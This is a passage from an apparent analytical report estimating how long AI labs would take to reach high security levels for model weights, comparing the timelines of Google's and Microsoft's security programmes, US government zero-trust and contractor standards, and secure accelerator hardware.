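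A lab may also have to work hard just to stay at the same level. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its exposure had been "growing faster than our defenses" before the spring effort. It was adding infrastructure quickly, its staff were using large numbers of autonomous agents, and Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers. The August risk report adds that new computing capacity comes from several providers, some with less mature security than others. A lab that doubles its number of clusters has to secure the new ones before it can claim any progress, and the rate of 0.03 levels a month does not measure that work.

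Attackers have improved too, and the budgets in RAND's attacker categories buy more than they did in 2024. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) finds that attackers who use AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Defences that would have stopped a million-dollar operation in 2024 may not stop one now. The labs may therefore have completed more than one level's worth of the measures on RAND's lists but gained less than one level of protection.

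Labs can probably install security measures faster than one level in 34 months, because that pace also reflects the growth of their systems and the progress of their attackers. Correcting for those two factors would make an estimate of when a lab will be safe from states too optimistic, since the lab has to deal with both. Defenders also have AI, so the balance could shift in their favour.

The most important objection is that the labs do not seem to have been trying for SL5. ASL-3 deliberately left the most capable state operations out of scope, and xAI set itself a similar aim. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "could do a lot more", and she saw a mismatch between their warnings about AI and their spending on security. Rosen said that to go further, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control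 their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can reach, all of which could slow the development of new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Anthropic says it is investing heavily to close the gap. In spring 2026, when it put security first, most teams took about three months to meet criteria that the company had not met in the year after activating ASL-3. The slow pace of changes to access rights and network settings before 2026 therefore probably had more to do with priorities than with difficulty. But the reviews reported in December still put Anthropic no higher than SL3, and the next two levels need hardware and buildings that product engineers could not have produced in a few months.

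## How long large technology companies took to rebuild their security

Google and Microsoft have both tried to rebuild their security on a much larger scale than Anthropic did in spring 2026, and both have published enough to show how quickly the work went. Microsoft put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its latest programme and had met its targets for three objectives after 32 months. Google was still moving employees off old systems 13 years after its rebuild began.

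### Google after Operation Aurora

In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers had broken into its network, in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. It responded by redesigning how employees reach internal systems. The project, called BeyondCorp, began in 2010, according to Saltonstall (2017), *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*. Google has since called the whole effort a "decade-long journey".

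Under the old design, a computer on the office network could connect directly to internal servers, so an intruder who took over one computer had a route to many other systems. BeyondCorp sends all employees, whether in the office or in a café, through gateways that check their identity and the state of their device. For example, a laptop that lacks a critical security update may reach only the services that repair it. Security engineers call this approach zero trust.

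*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google first put a digital certificate on every device and made the network check it before letting the device on. Fully deploying that layer "took years", and it took several more before the network could also sort devices by how far Google trusted them.

Google built a second network with the final rules already in force and moved devices onto it, because it judged that tightening the old network one server at a time would be hard to coordinate and likely to interrupt people's work. Engineers installed a simulator on employees' computers to log any traffic the new network would have blocked. Once the main web applications were behind the gateway, software could identify the computers that were ready and move them automatically. More than half of the devices moved within a year.

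Google later made the new network the default. It moved everyone, site by site, except people whose jobs depended on an application that could not yet run on that network.

Peck and colleagues do not give exact dates for these stages or say how many people worked on them. A director set policy and a programme manager coordinated the work, while contributors from many teams came and went.

### What slowed Google down

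A gateway can only assess a device that it can identify, and Google did not have a complete list of its devices. According to Google's *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world at your company*, it had several partial lists and had to build a system to combine them. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) explain in *BeyondCorp* why this was difficult. The asset register identified a laptop by its serial number, the encryption records by its hard drive, and the certificate system by a certificate. Repairs moved parts between machines, and people made typing errors. Sometimes one record described two laptops, and somebody had to find the machines and read the labels.

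The combined inventory eventually drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Google also audited its whole fleet before putting BeyondCorp in place, and it had to reclassify some employees because people with the same job title did different work (Google, 2019).

Old applications caused the other large delay. Google had an advantage because most of its internal tools ran in a web browser and on similar infrastructure. Moving one of them was often as simple as changing an address record, according to a second Google post from 2019. But hardware engineers used drawing software that depended on shared network drives. Some programs needed a direct connection to a licence server, and others could not present a certificate. Each problem had to be diagnosed and fixed separately. Osborn and colleagues also found services still running that Google had supposedly shut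 down.

Google also moved slowly on purpose, to change the network without interrupting anyone's work, and it largely succeeded. BeyondCorp's share of all technical support requests fell from 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent. A company that feared an imminent theft could accept more disruption and move faster than Google did.

### The exceptions that stayed

*BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and Saltonstall, 2023) reports that the last 20 percent of Google's migration took disproportionate effort. Google had temporarily let employees with incompatible tools stay on the old network. There were too many to approve individually, so full-time staff could grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of known problems. Google also left holes in the new network for printers, direct remote logins between computers and an emergency chat system.

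These exceptions lasted much longer than planned. After the main rollout succeeded, managers lost interest and the remaining work was underfunded. Google switched off the analysis that had been finding incompatible tools. The number of people on the old network then grew, and the BeyondCorp team knew less and less about what those users needed.

Google had expected problems with exceptions. In 2016, Osborn and colleagues wrote that every exception for a service had an owner and an expiry date, enforced by software. Seven years later, Gonçalves and colleagues described widely used exceptions that were hard to trace to any one executive, and listed expiry dates among the lessons learned. The two papers may be about different kinds of exception, but at least some exceptions evidently did not follow the original rule.

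Google's old privileged network existed only in its offices, so during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, many teams that could not use the new system switched to an ordinary VPN, an encrypted connection into the company network. The VPN still granted access based on where people connected from, which BeyondCorp was meant to end, but Google could see and limit what each group reached. When the paper appeared in June 2023, Google was still moving the remaining VPN users to something better.

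BeyondCorp's goals resemble parts of SL2 and SL3 and overlap with several controls on Anthropic's ASL-3 list, such as device checks and a divided network. They do not include SL4's specialised hardware or SL5's isolated site. It is unclear how well BeyondCorp has protected against state attackers. Peck and colleagues measured its effect on support requests but not on break-ins, and successful state attacks often stay secret.

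### Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing

Microsoft's first big security programme was a response to worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*, Code Red, Nimda and other worms were attacking Windows systems around the world when Bill Gates emailed every employee on 15 January 2002. He made security a top priority under the name Trustworthy Computing. About 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training, according to a New York Times report cited in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*.

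Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system Microsoft shipped after the initiative took effect, according to Computerworld's *Gates pushed change in security culture at Microsoft*. In August 2004, 31 months after the memo, the company released Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large security update to its main desktop system. That year it also required every product team to follow its Security Development Lifecycle, which involves looking for likely attacks during design and testing for them before release. One participant recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that teams often criticised the process as it spread to all products.

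After its most powerful executive ordered better security in a memo, Microsoft took two to three years to make a security process compulsory. The work itself took longer. On the memo's first anniversary, Microsoft (2003) said it had already been working towards the goal for several years.

Trustworthy Computing doesn't correspond closely to any of RAND's levels, because it aimed to reduce flaws in the software Microsoft sold, while the levels describe how well an organisation protects its own secrets. A company could write software carefully and still leave an important key in the wrong place, which is roughly what happened to Microsoft two decades later.

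### The Secure Future Initiative

In June 2023 the US State Department noticed unusual activity in its email logs and alerted Microsoft. A hacking group known as Storm-0558, which analysts tie to the Chinese government, had been reading American officials' email for weeks. It had obtained a signing key, which can be used to create logins that Microsoft's systems accept as real. A further flaw let this key open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group accessed accounts at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

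The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed the retirement because securing the surrounding systems proved harder than expected. The board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts, also notes that security companies link Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora. If those companies are right, the group that prompted Google's redesign was still stealing from large technology companies 14 years later.

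Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023. Two months later it disclosed another break-in. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*, a Russian state group had entered through an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity at login, then reached corporate email. The Cyber Safety Review Board said the hackers also got into source code and internal systems.

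The board's review, dated March 2024, found that the Chinese intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It advised the company to consider giving new features lower priority until security had substantially improved. In May 2024 chief executive Satya Nadella made security Microsoft's top priority, and the company tied senior executives' pay to it.

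Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) gave the first figures, including the 34,000 engineers. By April 2025 they had worked for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of labour in total. That is roughly a thousand times the labour of Anthropic's reassigned product engineers during spring 2026, though much of Microsoft's effort went into products for its customers. By November 2025 the equivalent of 35,000 engineers were working on security, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

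Microsoft calls its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, on the technology site Thurrott, rejects that description because Microsoft kept working on its main products during SFI, whereas it had halted that work in 2002.

The table follows four measures through Microsoft's progress reports. A dash marks a date without a comparable figure.

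| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff logins that resist phishing | – | 92% | 99.6% | 99.97% |
| Login tokens checked by one standard piece of code | 73% | 90% | 94% | – |
| Credentials confined to one environment | – | about 94% | about 98% | 98.7% |
| Objectives at their target | – | None of 28 | None of 28 | 3 |

In April 2025, 17 months into its Secure Future Initiative (SFI), Microsoft counted five objectives as nearly complete. Seven months later it still counted five, according to its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three close to it and twelve with significant progress. If the initiative still had 28 objectives, the other ten had made less progress.

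Some of the slower work was basic. In November 2025, 72 percent of Microsoft's services recorded security events in the standard format. The company had completed 78 percent of a programme to remove excessive access rights, and had labelled 21 percent of its services' internet addresses so that it could control traffic between them. It is also still adding long-term work. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) sets 2029 as the goal for moving critical products to encryption that quantum computers cannot break.

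Microsoft made much faster progress on its signing keys. Ten months after launching SFI, it had put the keys for its two main login systems into tamper-resistant hardware and automated their replacement. It had moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential computing by April 2025, and about 95 percent of the machines that sign business logins by November 2025.

Overall, SFI looks most like an attempt at SL3, since it concentrates on strict access controls, separated networks and monitoring. Its treatment of signing keys is closer to SL4, because hardware protects them even if much of the surrounding software fails. The Russian break-in does not show whether any of this works, because Microsoft disclosed it when the programme was two months old.

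Microsoft's signing keys are the most encouraging precedent for an AI lab. Like model weights, they are a small number of extremely valuable secrets, and Microsoft secured them long before it finished securing the rest of the company. But keys are tiny compared with model weights, and Microsoft could protect them with hardware already on the market, whereas a lab can't buy a similar device for its weights.

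### Why the last tenth takes longest

Part of the explanation is that companies start with the easiest systems. Google first enforced its new rules on services that the change would hardly affect, and first moved the computers that were already compatible. This order brings protection early and lets engineers find mistakes while they do little damage, but the systems left at the end are the hardest to move.

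The effort per system also rises, and a tool with 30 users can take as much engineering as one with 30,000. One gateway handled most of Google's web applications, but the three holes in its new network each needed a separate solution. Google moved printing to an outside cloud service, built a special gateway for remote logins, and rebuilt the emergency chat system on different servers while making sure it would still work in a disaster.

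Old systems often have no owner who can decide to replace them. Google's remaining old tools supported work such as finance and building security and were spread across many departments, so no single executive could order the change. Relying on teams to update their own tools did not work. Progress resumed when Google set deadlines months in advance, provided engineers to help, and gave teams a formal way to ask for more time. Some groups had to go to senior management to find someone to take responsibility for the software they used.

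The amount of work also changes during the rebuild. Microsoft wrote in its first progress report that in many cases it would never reach 100 percent, because the systems to be fixed keep changing. The share of cloud flaws it fixed on time was 73 percent in April 2025 and 72 percent in November, after it widened the programme to cover more flaws. A company's security may therefore improve a good deal even when its percentage barely changes.

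The table shows that the last tenth of a rollout is not always slow. Microsoft expanded its phishing-resistant logins from 92 percent coverage to 99.97 percent in 15 months, though the comparison is rough because it switched from counting accounts to counting pairs of users and devices. Adoption of the standard check on login tokens slowed, as is more common, gaining 17 percentage points in seven months and only four in the next seven. The difference is probably that most employees can use the same kind of login, whereas each old application may have its own code for checking tokens.

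Attackers can choose the systems a company has left until last. The Russian group found an old test account, and Storm-0558 used a key that should have been retired two years earlier. In a company with a million pairs of users and devices, the missing 0.03 percent would be 300 ways to log in with weaker protection. The percentage of work completed is therefore useful for judging pace, but it can make a company look safer than it is.

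### How far the comparison applies to AI labs

An AI lab should have fewer old systems to secure than either of these companies. Microsoft had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers in 2024, and some of its systems dated back decades. Anthropic was still tiny by comparison in 2022, so little of what it runs today can be very old. A lab can also make its weights safer before it has secured every device. It can copy Google's best decision by building a new, strict environment for the weights, then moving the people and tools that need them into it.

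A lab's tools may be harder to move, though. Google's quick progress depended on web applications, and one of the exceptions it struggled to eliminate was for direct remote logins that carried a lot of data. AI researchers probably do much of their work through such logins. Labs are also adding computing clusters and suppliers quickly, and each can require more exceptions. Microsoft had a similar problem with acquisitions. In 2021 it let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a laptop to the corporate network without noticing that hackers had already compromised the laptop.

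Google and Microsoft were already very large when their programmes began, so their timelines do not show how fast a company of a few thousand people could move. These programmes are known because the companies chose to publish papers about them, which companies seldom do when a programme fails. Both companies also sell security products based on these programmes. The typical programme may well be slower.

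None of the three programmes aimed at SL5. Neither Google nor Microsoft had to put a critical system behind armed guards or run it without any outside connection, and the programmes' durations include no time for building such a site. The durations are better evidence of how long the software and organisational work takes, which a lab would have to do in any case. A lab could do much of that work while its buildings go up and its hardware is on order, so the work would delay SL5 only if it took longer than the construction.

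## How long governments and their contractors took to meet high-security standards

The US government sets written security standards with deadlines and has auditors check compliance, so outsiders can compare planned time with actual time. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, set their own goals and graded their own progress. RAND's lists for the security levels cite several of the government's standards, so the government's record is a rough guide to how long parts of each level take.

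### The standards RAND cites

CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, divides progress towards zero trust into four stages, and RAND assigns one stage to each level from SL1 to SL4. At the lowest stage, "Traditional", staff configure most controls by hand. At the highest, "Optimal", systems automatically grant access for only as long as a task needs it and keep rechecking the user and the device.

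SL3 adds SP 800-171, security requirements from the US standards agency NIST for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. RAND also expected SL3 to include the measures in Level 3 of CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, once the Pentagon finished writing them. SL4 cites FedRAMP High, the strictest grade in the programme that approves cloud services for unclassified federal data. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret/SCI material, which includes the government's most closely held intelligence.

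| Level | Outside standard | Observed time |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Zero trust, "Traditional" stage | None; this is where most organisations start |
| SL2 | Zero trust, "Initial" stage | 32 months for large civilian agencies to report meeting over 90 percent of a first set of goals |
| SL3 | Zero trust, "Advanced" stage | Unfinished in much of government five years after the 2021 order |
| SL3 | SP 800-171, later CMMC Level 3 | No general requirement for outside certification almost nine years after the SP 800-171 deadline |
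| SL3 | Insider threat programme | Five years from the presidential order to the deadline for contractors |
| SL4 | Zero trust, "Optimal" stage | No large agency has a completion date to measure |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Often more than a year before 2025; faster since |
| SL5 | Equivalent of Top Secret/SCI | No single duration; it depends on accredited rooms and cleared staff |

These standards match RAND's security levels only loosely. RAND focuses on the measures a standard requires, and for CMMC it explicitly excludes the certification process. Each standard is also only one item on RAND's long list of requirements. A lab that met FedRAMP High would still need an isolated weight store and specialised hardware to reach SL4.

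### Zero trust in civilian agencies

In May 2021, a few months after Russian hackers were found to have entered several federal agencies through the software supplier SolarWinds, President Biden ordered agencies to modernise their security. The White House budget office set specific zero-trust goals in a memorandum in January 2022. Agencies had until the end of fiscal year 2024, 32 months later, to meet them, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

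The work at the centre of government went quickly. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the 55 parts of the order that told lead agencies to assist or direct the others. The lead agencies had fully completed 49 of them within three years.

The agencies also appeared to meet, or nearly meet, their own deadline. In September 2024 the federal chief information officer reported that each of the 24 largest agencies was more than 90 percent of the way to the goals, according to GovEvents' *Zero Trust Passes Key Milestone*. The government as a whole was at 87 percent. But the goals covered only the early part of the work. A draft of the *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* described the strategy as "a starting point" and not a full guide to a mature design.

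GAO returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Cybersecurity*, which examines the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. As of August, 23 months after the deadline, only five agencies had addressed all the federal guidance GAO selected. Agency officials blamed a lack of staff and money, among other things.

Bracken (2026) gives a useful account of GAO's finding, but the headline, *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, goes too far. GAO mostly graded plans and records, and an agency with a poor plan could still have good defences, or the reverse.

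The guidance asks agencies to document how far zero trust has progressed on all their most valuable and highest-impact systems. Thirteen of the 22 had done so, six had done it in part, and three had not done it. Nine large agencies therefore could not say exactly where their most important systems stood, two years after they had all reported being more than 90 percent finished. Google had the same trouble with its inventory of laptops, and an AI lab will have it too if it cannot list every copy of its weights.

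Some delays seem much longer than the task justifies. In November 2022 GAO recommended that the Secret Service move its public-facing systems to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. GAO still listed this as open in January 2026 because the agency had not sent enough evidence to close it. The Secret Service has plenty of experience with determined adversaries, so indifference to security probably doesn't explain the delay.

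### The Pentagon's 2027 target

The Pentagon gave itself more time and a harder task. Its November 2022 strategy requires every part of the department to reach a "target" level of zero trust by 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026) counts 91 activities for the target level and 61 more for the "advanced" level above it.

The National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the 91 activities into phases. In the first 14, an organisation finds out what data, applications, devices and users it has. In the next 36 it builds a secure foundation, and in the last 41 it begins to connect its separate tools. The agency published this guidance in January 2026, when nearly two-thirds of the time between the strategy and the deadline had passed. It had not yet written guides for the advanced level.

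In February 2025 the department's 58 components had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The chief of staff of the zero-trust office said the department was "not anywhere close to being done". To finish on time, it would have to complete activities more than five times as fast in the remaining 31 months as it had in the first 27. The 14 percent figure probably exaggerates the shortfall, because it excludes partly finished activities, and many could be completed together near the end.

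Later evidence suggests the Pentagon was still struggling. In 2025 GAO found that four of the department's 24 major business IT programmes had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline. In November 2026, less than 11 months before that deadline, the agency that runs the department's networks was looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system. The agency called such a system the "critical first layer" of the design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). The department's components already have their own identity systems.

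The same agency has also received permission to speed up the move for defence organisations outside the military services, according to MeriTalk. One of them, which handles security clearances, has about 1.4 million user logins. Many belong to people who don't have the department's standard smart card, such as retirees, relatives and new recruits. An AI lab doesn't have to give access to a comparable group of people, at least not to anything near its weights.

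### Contractors and SP 800-171

The closest precedent for a company is the Pentagon's attempt to secure its suppliers. Defence contractors had to implement SP 800-171 by 31 December 2017. The Pentagon largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance, and in 2019 its inspector general found that they were not consistently applying the required controls.

The Pentagon set up CMMC that year so that outside assessors would check contractors' compliance. It published a first version in 2020, simplified it in 2021 and began phasing CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025, almost eight years after the original deadline. The first phase still relied mainly on contractors assessing themselves.

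Phase 2 of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program, CMMC, would have required many contractors to get outside assessments from 10 November 2026. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and ordered a 60-day review (Wakeman 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc 2026) attributes the suspension to prohibitive costs and too few assessors. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media 2026) puts the estimated cost to small businesses at over $7 billion.

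The security requirements themselves stayed in force. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, notes that the Pentagon can still demand self-assessments. A vendor's survey, covered in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, found that most responding contractors either held the middle grade of certification or were working towards it. Firms that answer such a survey are probably keener on certification than average.

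So the eight or nine years measure how long the government took to organise checking, and many contractors may have installed the controls much sooner. Nobody knows how many did, because the checks never became widespread. The Pentagon's own systems provide indirect evidence. In 2022, GAO found that they met 78 percent of the 110 requirements in CMMC's middle grade, according to the news digest Pub K Group. That was more than four years after the deadline the Pentagon had set for its suppliers.

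An AI lab has more money than almost any of the small firms that found CMMC too expensive, and it could hire assessors immediately. The shortage of CMMC assessors still suggests that labs could struggle to find people to test their defenses against state attackers. Far fewer people can test whether a system would withstand a foreign intelligence service than can check it against a list of 110 requirements.

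### Approval for sensitive and secret cloud data

FedRAMP approval normally has three stages. A cloud provider brings its service up to the standard, an independent assessor tests it, and government officials review the evidence. For years the whole process commonly took more than a year, and providers complained more about waiting for the review than about the security work.

In 2025 the agency that runs FedRAMP said it had cut the average time for its own review from over a year to about five weeks. That figure leaves out the time a provider spends getting ready. The agency also started a new route, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with evidence that software collects automatically. The new route began with services that hold low-risk data, so its early speed is weak evidence about how long FedRAMP High takes.

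Impact Level 6 is the Pentagon's grade for cloud services that hold data classified up to Secret. These services must run on infrastructure separate from the public internet and use staff with security clearances. RAND doesn't cite Impact Level 6, but it falls between the standards for SL4 and SL5.

Microsoft made its hosted version of OpenAI's models generally available to commercial customers in January 2023. It announced FedRAMP High approval for the service 19 months later, in August 2024, and Impact Level 6 approval after 27 months, in April 2025. Microsoft may not have applied immediately, so the approvals themselves could have taken less time. But it already had accredited government clouds to host the service, and a lab without one would have to build it.

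These approvals also cover only the copy of a model in the government cloud, not the copies on the lab's own research clusters.

### Insider threat programmes

RAND bases SL3's insider threat programme partly on guidance from a federal task force. President Obama created the task force by executive order in October 2011, after a soldier passed hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The order required agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect such insiders.

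The White House issued minimum standards 13 months after the order. In June 2015 GAO reported that all six Pentagon components it had examined had begun programmes, but only three had worked out what normal activity on their networks looked like. Without that baseline, an organisation is unlikely to notice abnormal activity. In May 2016 the Pentagon told contractors with access to classified information to have their own programmes by the end of November, five years after the order.

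Edward Snowden copied National Security Agency files in the second year of this effort. In 2023, its twelfth year, investigators traced a large leak of intelligence documents to Jack Teixeira, a young airman. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in Teixeira's unit had known about some of his suspicious behaviour and had not fully reported it. The programmes were formally well established by then, but getting colleagues to report one another took longer. An AI lab with an open research culture may find getting staff to do this at least as hard.

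### What the government did in 30 days

The government once moved much faster. In June 2015, after the theft of the 22 million personnel records, the federal chief information officer ordered a 30-day "cyber sprint". Agencies had to fix critical software flaws, cut the number of users with special privileges and make people log in with something stronger than a password.

The White House reported at the end of July that the share of civilian agency users who had to log in with a strong method, usually a smart card, had risen from 42 to 72 percent. Among privileged users, whose accounts are the most useful to an attacker, the share had risen from 33 to nearly 75 percent.

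Agencies could do this because they had already done most of the slow work. A 2004 presidential directive had required them to issue smart cards, and by 2015 most employees carried one, but many agencies still let them log in with a password. After 11 years of issuing cards, agencies got a large share of employees to use them within one month. Anthropic's effort in spring 2026 was similar in that respect, since engineers can change access rights and network settings without waiting for equipment.

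The sprint could neither replace old applications that could not read cards nor divide networks that agencies had built as one. It also left more than a quarter of users on weaker logins. Six years later, Biden's order still required agencies to adopt multi-factor login, this time within 180 days.

The case supports the SL5 Task Force's idea of readiness, but it doesn't suggest that a lab could skip the slow work and catch up in an emergency.

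### Why governments are slower than a lab would be

Some of these delays come from constraints that a lab does not share, such as government budgeting and procurement rules. An agency that discovers it needs new equipment may have to request the money in the next budget and then buy the equipment under rules that allow losing bidders to protest. A lab's chief executive can approve the purchase the same day.

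Government systems are also older and more numerous. The consultancy Guidehouse says that large departments still struggle to divide up their networks and to see everything on them. Guidehouse has an interest in saying so because it sells help with such projects, but GAO's figures on undocumented systems are consistent with its claim.

Authority is probably the biggest difference between government departments and an AI lab. The health department told GAO that it tracks zero trust across its many component agencies but has no central plan, and the Pentagon has 58 components to coordinate. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) quotes the general in charge of the Pentagon's networks as saying that, without a standard architecture, "we won't be able to drive at the speed required". A lab of a few thousand people can choose one architecture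 and impose it internally, but it doesn't have the same authority over its cloud providers and chip suppliers.

A lab that wanted to move fast should therefore beat most of the durations in the table, perhaps by a wide margin for anything that depends on budgets or on agreement between departments. It would save much less time on removing incompatible software, which also delayed Google, even though Google is rich and has a single chain of command.

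### Why a certificate may arrive before the security does

The durations could also be too short, because they end when an organisation meets a standard, which may not be enough to stop state attackers. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said "Compliance doesn't equal security" when defending the CMMC pause (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). In her view, a certificate records a company's position on one day, while the threat keeps changing. But she was justifying a decision to drop an outside check, and self-assessment does little to solve the problem she described.

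Systems with government security approval have still been breached. Microsoft's cloud email service had federal approval when the Storm-0558 group used it to read the State Department's messages in 2023. In November 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported a breach that could expose tactical, personnel and logistics data. Any such platform needs formal authorisation before it can hold military data. Experts quoted in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) concluded that zero trust is a moving target and never a finished state.

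The Pentagon designed CMMC Level 3, its highest certification for unclassified work, for contractors facing advanced persistent threats, a term that mostly refers to state hacking groups. RAND places it at SL3 anyway and expects it to be useful against persistent attackers who are not states. If RAND is right, a company could spend years earning the certificate and still not be ready for state attackers.

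### Standards for AI data centres

None of the standards in the table was written for AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used ones with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that many of their controls still apply but important parts are missing.

A lab could meet FedRAMP High and still leave two gaps open. Ordinary standards are written for networks where a company can inspect traffic as it crosses from one part to another. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data pass directly between the chips, and there is often nowhere to put an inspection point and no equipment fast enough for the job. Training runs also save frequent checkpoints, which are portable copies of the unfinished model's weights, so that work can resume after a fault. Existing standards give too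 little guidance on protecting these copies.

Work on better standards is at an early stage. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. About a year later, NIST released a first draft of SP 800-239, with comments open until 25 September 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft covers the computing environment, including access, management, computation and storage. NIST left the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, and these are most of the things a lab has to plan years ahead for SL5.

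Several other documents are in preparation. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, a framework for AI data centres from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two "overlays" from the SL5 Task Force. An overlay adapts an existing standard to a special case, which is quicker than writing a new one. One overlay adapts the rules for building rooms that hold classified intelligence.

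The timeline for SP 800-171 gives an idea of how long the rest could take. NIST published it in June 2015, and contractors had 30 months, until the end of 2017, to comply. If NIST finished SP 800-239 in mid-2027 and the government gave labs the same 30 months, the deadline would fall at the end of 2029, which is the end of the SL5 Task Force's target range. SP 800-239 is also currently voluntary and does not cover buildings or people. Contractors' compliance with SP 800-171 still has no reliable outside checking, long after the 2017 deadline.

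A lab doesn't have to wait for any of this. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems, which are also the basis of FedRAMP High, and documenting where AI hardware needs something different. It also advises labs to immediately treat the places where they store checkpoints as highly privileged systems. The lack of a finished standard mainly delays an assessor's confirmation that a lab has met it, which is the last of the four meanings of "reached".

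## Lead times for secure chips, equipment and buildings

A lab can change access rights and network settings as soon as it decides to. The hardware and buildings for SL5 take longer because somebody has to design and make them. The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026) sets requirements for both but gives no duration for any single item, so the times below come from comparable projects.

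The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world, where the lab trains its models and uses them internally. This network contains smaller, more isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, for the machines that work directly with the weights. Researchers on the larger network can send requests to an enclave, but a hardware limit on outgoing data keeps anyone from copying the model. The larger network can span several sites, including offices, but each enclave has to fit in a single site.

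### What the chips have to do

AI models run on accelerators, chips designed for the calculations involved in training and using a model. Each accelerator works under the control of a server's main processor, the CPU. Normally, an attacker who takes over the server can also read the accelerator's memory, including the weights. The draft calls for accelerators that protect the weights even then, with five features:

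- **Hardware root of trust:** a small protected part of the chip holds a secret key from the factory. It checks the software the chip starts with and can prove to another machine that the chip is genuine.
- **Memory isolation:** the accelerator itself decides what the server may read, and the server cannot overrule it.
- **Encrypted links:** accelerators encrypt the data they send one another, so that a tap on the cable reveals nothing useful.
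- **Tamper protection:** the chip detects physical interference with the parts where data is unencrypted during a calculation, and may respond by erasing the data.
- **Signed code only:** the accelerator refuses to run any program without a valid digital signature.

With all five, the weights enter the chip encrypted, are readable only inside it and leave it encrypted again.

### How close NVIDIA's chips are

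According to the draft, Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA accelerators, has two main gaps. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment in the CPU, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection may be able to reach the accelerator as well. The second gap is that commercial designs are not meant to protect against physical attacks.

That second criticism is slightly too strong. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between CPU and accelerator, among the threats the chips should resist, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. But a state running a top-priority operation can carry out sophisticated attacks, so the gap remains for SL5. On the H100, from the generation before Blackwell, NVIDIA left the accelerator's own memory unencrypted because it considered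 that memory safe from everyday attack tools.

NVIDIA has made more progress on the links between chips. In H100 systems, data passed between accelerators unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it for groups of up to eight accelerators. NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection among the 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs in a rack, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA announced the system in January 2026, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it has since gone into production.

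A large training run needs many such racks. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 accelerators, which would fill about 350 of them. NVIDIA sells separate encryption for traffic between racks, but it protects that traffic only if the data centre's operator uses it. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* notes that the fast networks in AI data centres are often unencrypted and poorly monitored.

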